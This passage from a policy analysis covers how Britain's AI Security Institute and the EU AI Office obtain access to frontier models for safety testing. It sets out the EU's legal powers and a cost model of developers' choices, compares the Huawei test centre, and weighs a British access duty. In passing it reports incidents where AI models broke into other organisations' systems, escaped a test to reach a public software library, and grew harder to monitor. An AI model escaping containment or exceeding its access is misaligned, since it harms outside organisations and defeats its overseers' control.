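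AISI's position is better than the MHRA's in one respect. The MHRA's influence came from formal roles, which the EMA reassigned and the MHRA could not win back by doing good work. AISI never had a vote on whether to release a model. Its influence over developers came mostly from finding flaws, which it could start doing again when it regained access in October 2026. But the EMA found replacements for British experts within two years of the referendum. Developers could likewise replace AISI with private evaluators during a long exclusion, and might then have little reason to invite it back.

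## Access required by law or by market entry

A country that cannot rely on goodwill could make access a legal duty or a condition of selling in its market. The EU chose a legal duty, and since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to models and fine developers that refuse. Britain made access a condition of selling for Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which let British-vetted experts examine its products so that British networks could keep buying them. Both approaches give a company a reason to cooperate with testers, but neither binds the company's home state.

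### What the EU can demand

According to the European Commission, the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers of the Office, backed by fines.

| Article | What it allows | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To assess whether a developer complies with the Act |
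| 92 | Test a model and demand access to it | If the information falls short, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If the developer breaks the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If it broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

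Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a demand for information from a model's developer must state its purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model for systemic risks (roughly, dangers of large-scale harm from the most capable models) after consulting a board of national representatives. Refusing access is itself a ground for a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

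Detailed rules followed in July 2026 and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can get access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the tests, so that the developer can't see which weaknesses the testers are looking for. AISI is not publicly known to have had access this deep to any closed model.

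The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which know the frontier models well because they work inside the companies that make them. Christoph already thinks there are very few qualified evaluators.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that serious damage could follow. A medicines regulator has a much easier task, because a new drug stays off the market until the company has shown that it is safe and effective.

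### Models that are not yet on sale

Institutes most want access to a model before launch, but it is disputed whether the EU can require this. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. In July Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that advanced models must be evaluated before they enter the EU market (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But developers can do that evaluation themselves, so a duty to evaluate a model does not by itself oblige them to let the AI Office test it.

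Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the Act applies to models still in testing. He explained that the Act is product legislation, and its main concepts concern placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) go further and argue that the Act doesn't cover testing because of its exemption for research.

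The Commission has the better argument when a developer is about to launch a model in Europe, because the duties are meant to reduce risks before customers are exposed to them. Its position is much weaker when the developer keeps a model to itself or offers it only to American organisations. Such models may be the most dangerous, but the developer can argue that it has placed nothing on the EU market.

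Procedure is another problem. The AI Office can begin an evaluation to check compliance only after it has asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It then has to consult the board and give the developer time to provide access. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended within about a week of launch. The EU would struggle to complete a first compulsory evaluation that quickly, although it could prepare for a developer's next model while examining the current one.

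### How the EU has used its powers

The powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. The office asked how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

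Further requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. AISI would have had to accept those documents or ask for more without being able to compel the companies to provide them.

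*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman's warning on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By late November there was no public sign that it had ordered an evaluation, restricted a model or fined anyone. Yet Soares reports that the Commission has already acknowledged one breach, in which OpenAI did not file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

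Four months is too short to call the powers a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against large online platforms within months of getting powers over them, but fined none in the first year. That pace is workable for drug regulators and banks, but an AI developer can replace its best model several times in a year.

The AI Office is also short of testers. Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, wrote in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no powers. Virkkunen has promised more capacity for evaluations by 2027. Until then, the AI Office could win a legal right to a model's parameters but have few people who could use them well.

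### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU spent much of 2026 trying to get access to the Mythos models, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. The talks lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they began around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In early June, the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. Virkkunen said that month that access would become mandatory in August where the Commission needed it.

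The American export order of 12 June cut the EU off within days of the offer. ENISA may not have had the model yet, because *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pledged Mythos 5 three months before ENISA could use it. The order ended on 30 June, but a Commission spokesman did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

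AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, more than six weeks before that announcement. Britain had no law to rely on, while the EU had one for most of that period. But AISI had worked with Anthropic for two years and had tested the safeguards of the same underlying model before launch. The comparison is therefore better evidence that an established relationship helps than that a legal duty is weak.

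There is no public evidence that the EU used its new powers to get Mythos 5. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The powers took effect during the wait, so Anthropic may have preferred to offer access before the Commission demanded it. But Anthropic had been working with Washington since June to bring back its foreign partners, which could explain the timing equally well.

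Nieuws.nl reported that ENISA still could not use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched it nine days earlier for American organisations only, so AISI had no access either. OpenAI had given both ENISA and AISI its GPT-6 Astra. Europe's legal powers and Britain's reliance on goodwill had produced the same access to the two models that mattered most that month.

Anthropic also gave its model to ENISA, which helps organisations defend themselves, but not to the AI Office, which can recommend fines. RUSI wrote in June that AI companies were reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so ENISA's general findings may reach the regulator anyway. It is unclear whether Anthropic set any limits on this sharing.

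### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose a host state demands access and the developer's home state objects. If the company considers only money, it will grant access when refusing would cost it more:

*pF* + *wM* > *C* + *qS*

The left side gives the expected costs of refusing access. *F* is the host state's fine, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. *M* is the business lost if the host restricts the model, and *w* is the chance of that restriction. On the right side, *C* is the cost of providing access, including staff time and the risk of leaks. *S* is the cost of punishment at home, and *q* is the chance that granting access leads to it.

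The following figures are invented. A developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, of which €8 billion comes from the EU. If it refuses access, it estimates a 25% chance of a €600 million fine, half the legal maximum, and a 5% chance of losing half a year's EU revenue. The expected costs are €150 million and €200 million, so refusal has a total expected cost of €350 million, compared with €20 million for providing access. If the home state shut down all the company's models for 18 days, the length of the June order, the company would lose about €2 billion in revenue.

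| Position of the home state | Chance of a shutdown if the company grants access | Expected cost of granting access | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0% | €20 million | Grant access |
| Informal request to wait | 5% | €120 million | Grant access |
| Legal ban | 50% | €1,020 million | Refuse |

The company's choice changes once the chance of a shutdown passes 16.5%. Under a voluntary agreement with no fine and no threat to sales, even a mild hint from the home state can be enough to change it. A legal duty can therefore outweigh a request like the one the White House made in September, provided the company doesn't read the request as a threat, but it will rarely outweigh a formal ban.

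A ban is also stronger than it appears in the table. The June letter threatened criminal penalties, and executives are unlikely to risk prison to spare the company a fine. The ban would probably also reduce the European fine, because a developer could argue that it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them.

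The threat to sales would not have worked in June either. Anthropic had already switched off both models for every customer, so the EU could not have reduced the company's European revenue from them any further. But in September, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models went on general sale while AISI reportedly had to wait. A host state that could have held up those sales would have had leverage. Mythos 5.1 is a harder case, because Anthropic was not selling it in Europe.

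A smaller market also gives a government less leverage. If the same developer earned €1.6 billion a year in Britain, an equal risk of losing half a year's revenue would add only €40 million to the cost of refusal. With the same expected fine, the company would give in to its home state once the chance of a shutdown reached 8.5%, about half the European figure. Britain could set a higher fine, but a company can leave a market where the fine exceeds its expected profits.

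Companies differ in what they could lose. In 2024, $102 billion of Alphabet's revenue, or 29%, came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its annual report. Most of that came from businesses such as advertising, which a ban on one AI model would barely affect. A fine based on worldwide turnover would therefore hurt Alphabet much more than losing European sales of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business, so losing a market for their models is a more serious threat to them than a fine.

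The calculation also leaves out a third choice, challenging the home state. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A legal duty abroad could help a company that wanted to resist, because its executives could tell Washington that refusing testers would break European law. Under a voluntary agreement, they would have to explain why they were choosing to ignore their own government. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly contested the September request, and a company that depends on its government's favour may not want to resist even if it has a legal reason to.

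### The British centre that tested Huawei

Britain has made a foreign company open its products to testers before. Huawei had become a major supplier to British telecoms networks, and officials worried that China could use the equipment to spy on Britain or disrupt it. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff had British security clearance and could read the company's source code. From 2014 a board led by a senior British cyber official reported on the centre's work.

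No statute required Huawei to do any of this. It wanted to sell to British operators, and the government tolerated those sales only with the testing in place. Operators could also buy from Ericsson and Nokia, so Britain could credibly threaten to do without Huawei.

In its 2019 report, the board said the centre had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year's work, along with serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. The board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. One long-standing obstacle was that the testers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. AI testers have the same difficulty when a developer changes a model after they have examined an early version.

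Access gave the centre more influence over the British government than over Huawei. The board complained that the company had made little progress on the underlying faults. In January 2020, ministers, who had years of such evidence, let Huawei supply part of the new 5G networks but barred it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share elsewhere at 35%.

American sanctions upset that compromise in May 2020 by stopping chipmakers around the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other components, and the NCSC concluded it could no longer be confident of managing the risks of the new equipment. In July the British government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

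The United States, a third country, changed the product the testers were vouching for. The testers had not lost access, and China, Huawei's home state, had not intervened. American pressure on Britain to exclude Huawei probably made the decision easier too, but the technical problem was real. An AI institute could face a similar problem if the US government cut a foreign developer off from the chips or cloud services its models run on.

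Control over market entry gives Britain less leverage with American AI developers. If Britain excluded one for refusing tests, most of the alternatives of similar quality would come from other American companies, which answer to the same government. Chinese open-weight models are another option, but they are less capable and raise their own security concerns. The British government could more easily use its power as a buyer, by requiring testing before departments use a model. This would inconvenience far fewer people than excluding the model from the whole country.

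### The case for a British duty

British ministers have moved away from legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a law by December 2026. Pressure to regulate has grown since the summer's incidents. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

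If the law required developers to give AISI access to their models, AISI would have a right to that access rather than only an understanding with the developers. Parliament could settle the details that the memoranda with developers leave open. A company that refused access would have to do so openly and give a reason, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to do in September.

The duty to grant access would be most useful against informal pressure. Parliament could write the law to excuse a developer only if a published legal order in its home country forbade it to grant access. To keep AISI out, the White House would then have to issue such an order rather than make a private request. An order takes more political effort and is open to challenge in court. With this exception, Britain would give up the cases it was likely to lose anyway.

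### The case against it

If Britain alone required access, a company might launch late there or not at all, as the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears. Meta, for example, launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in Britain and the United States, citing uncertainty about EU rules. If the duty applied only to British sales, a company could also release a model in America first and give it to AISI afterwards. British customers would still benefit from the tests, but AISI would have no influence over the American launch.

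The US government might also retaliate. A law aimed mostly at American companies would make it harder for British ministers to win favours through quiet lobbying, as they reportedly did in October. The EU accepted a similar risk, but its market is much larger than Britain's.

The most serious worry for AISI itself is that developers would share less with a regulator. Much of what made its work with Anthropic productive, such as daily contact and candour about known weaknesses, is hard to demand by law. A statute can oblige a company to provide a model and documents, but the company's lawyers may then decide that engineers should volunteer nothing else, and staff have good reason to keep quiet if a candid remark could lead to a fine.

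RUSI's remark about the AI Office and Anthropic's choice of ENISA both support this worry, but only weakly, because the AI Office is new and has few testers, which gives companies other reasons to prefer ENISA or AISI. Banking suggests that power and openness can go together, because regulators can punish the same banks in which they place inspectors. But banks cannot operate without a licence, and they have had decades to get used to the arrangement.

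Parliament could reduce the problem by leaving penalties to another body and limiting what AISI could pass on to it. The limits would need exceptions, because testers who discovered that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to tell whoever could stop its release. Developers would know this, but they would still have less to fear from reporting an ordinary flaw.

A narrow legal duty on developers to give AISI minimum access to models about to go on sale in Britain would probably do more good than harm, provided deeper cooperation stayed voluntary. AISI would still depend on developers for everything above the minimum, so it would keep most of its reasons to stay on good terms with them. The duty would not have restored access during the June order, and it would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 that a company offers only to Americans. With the duty in place, AISI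 might well have had access to Opus 5.5, and to the GPT-6 models launched alongside it in September, before the public did.
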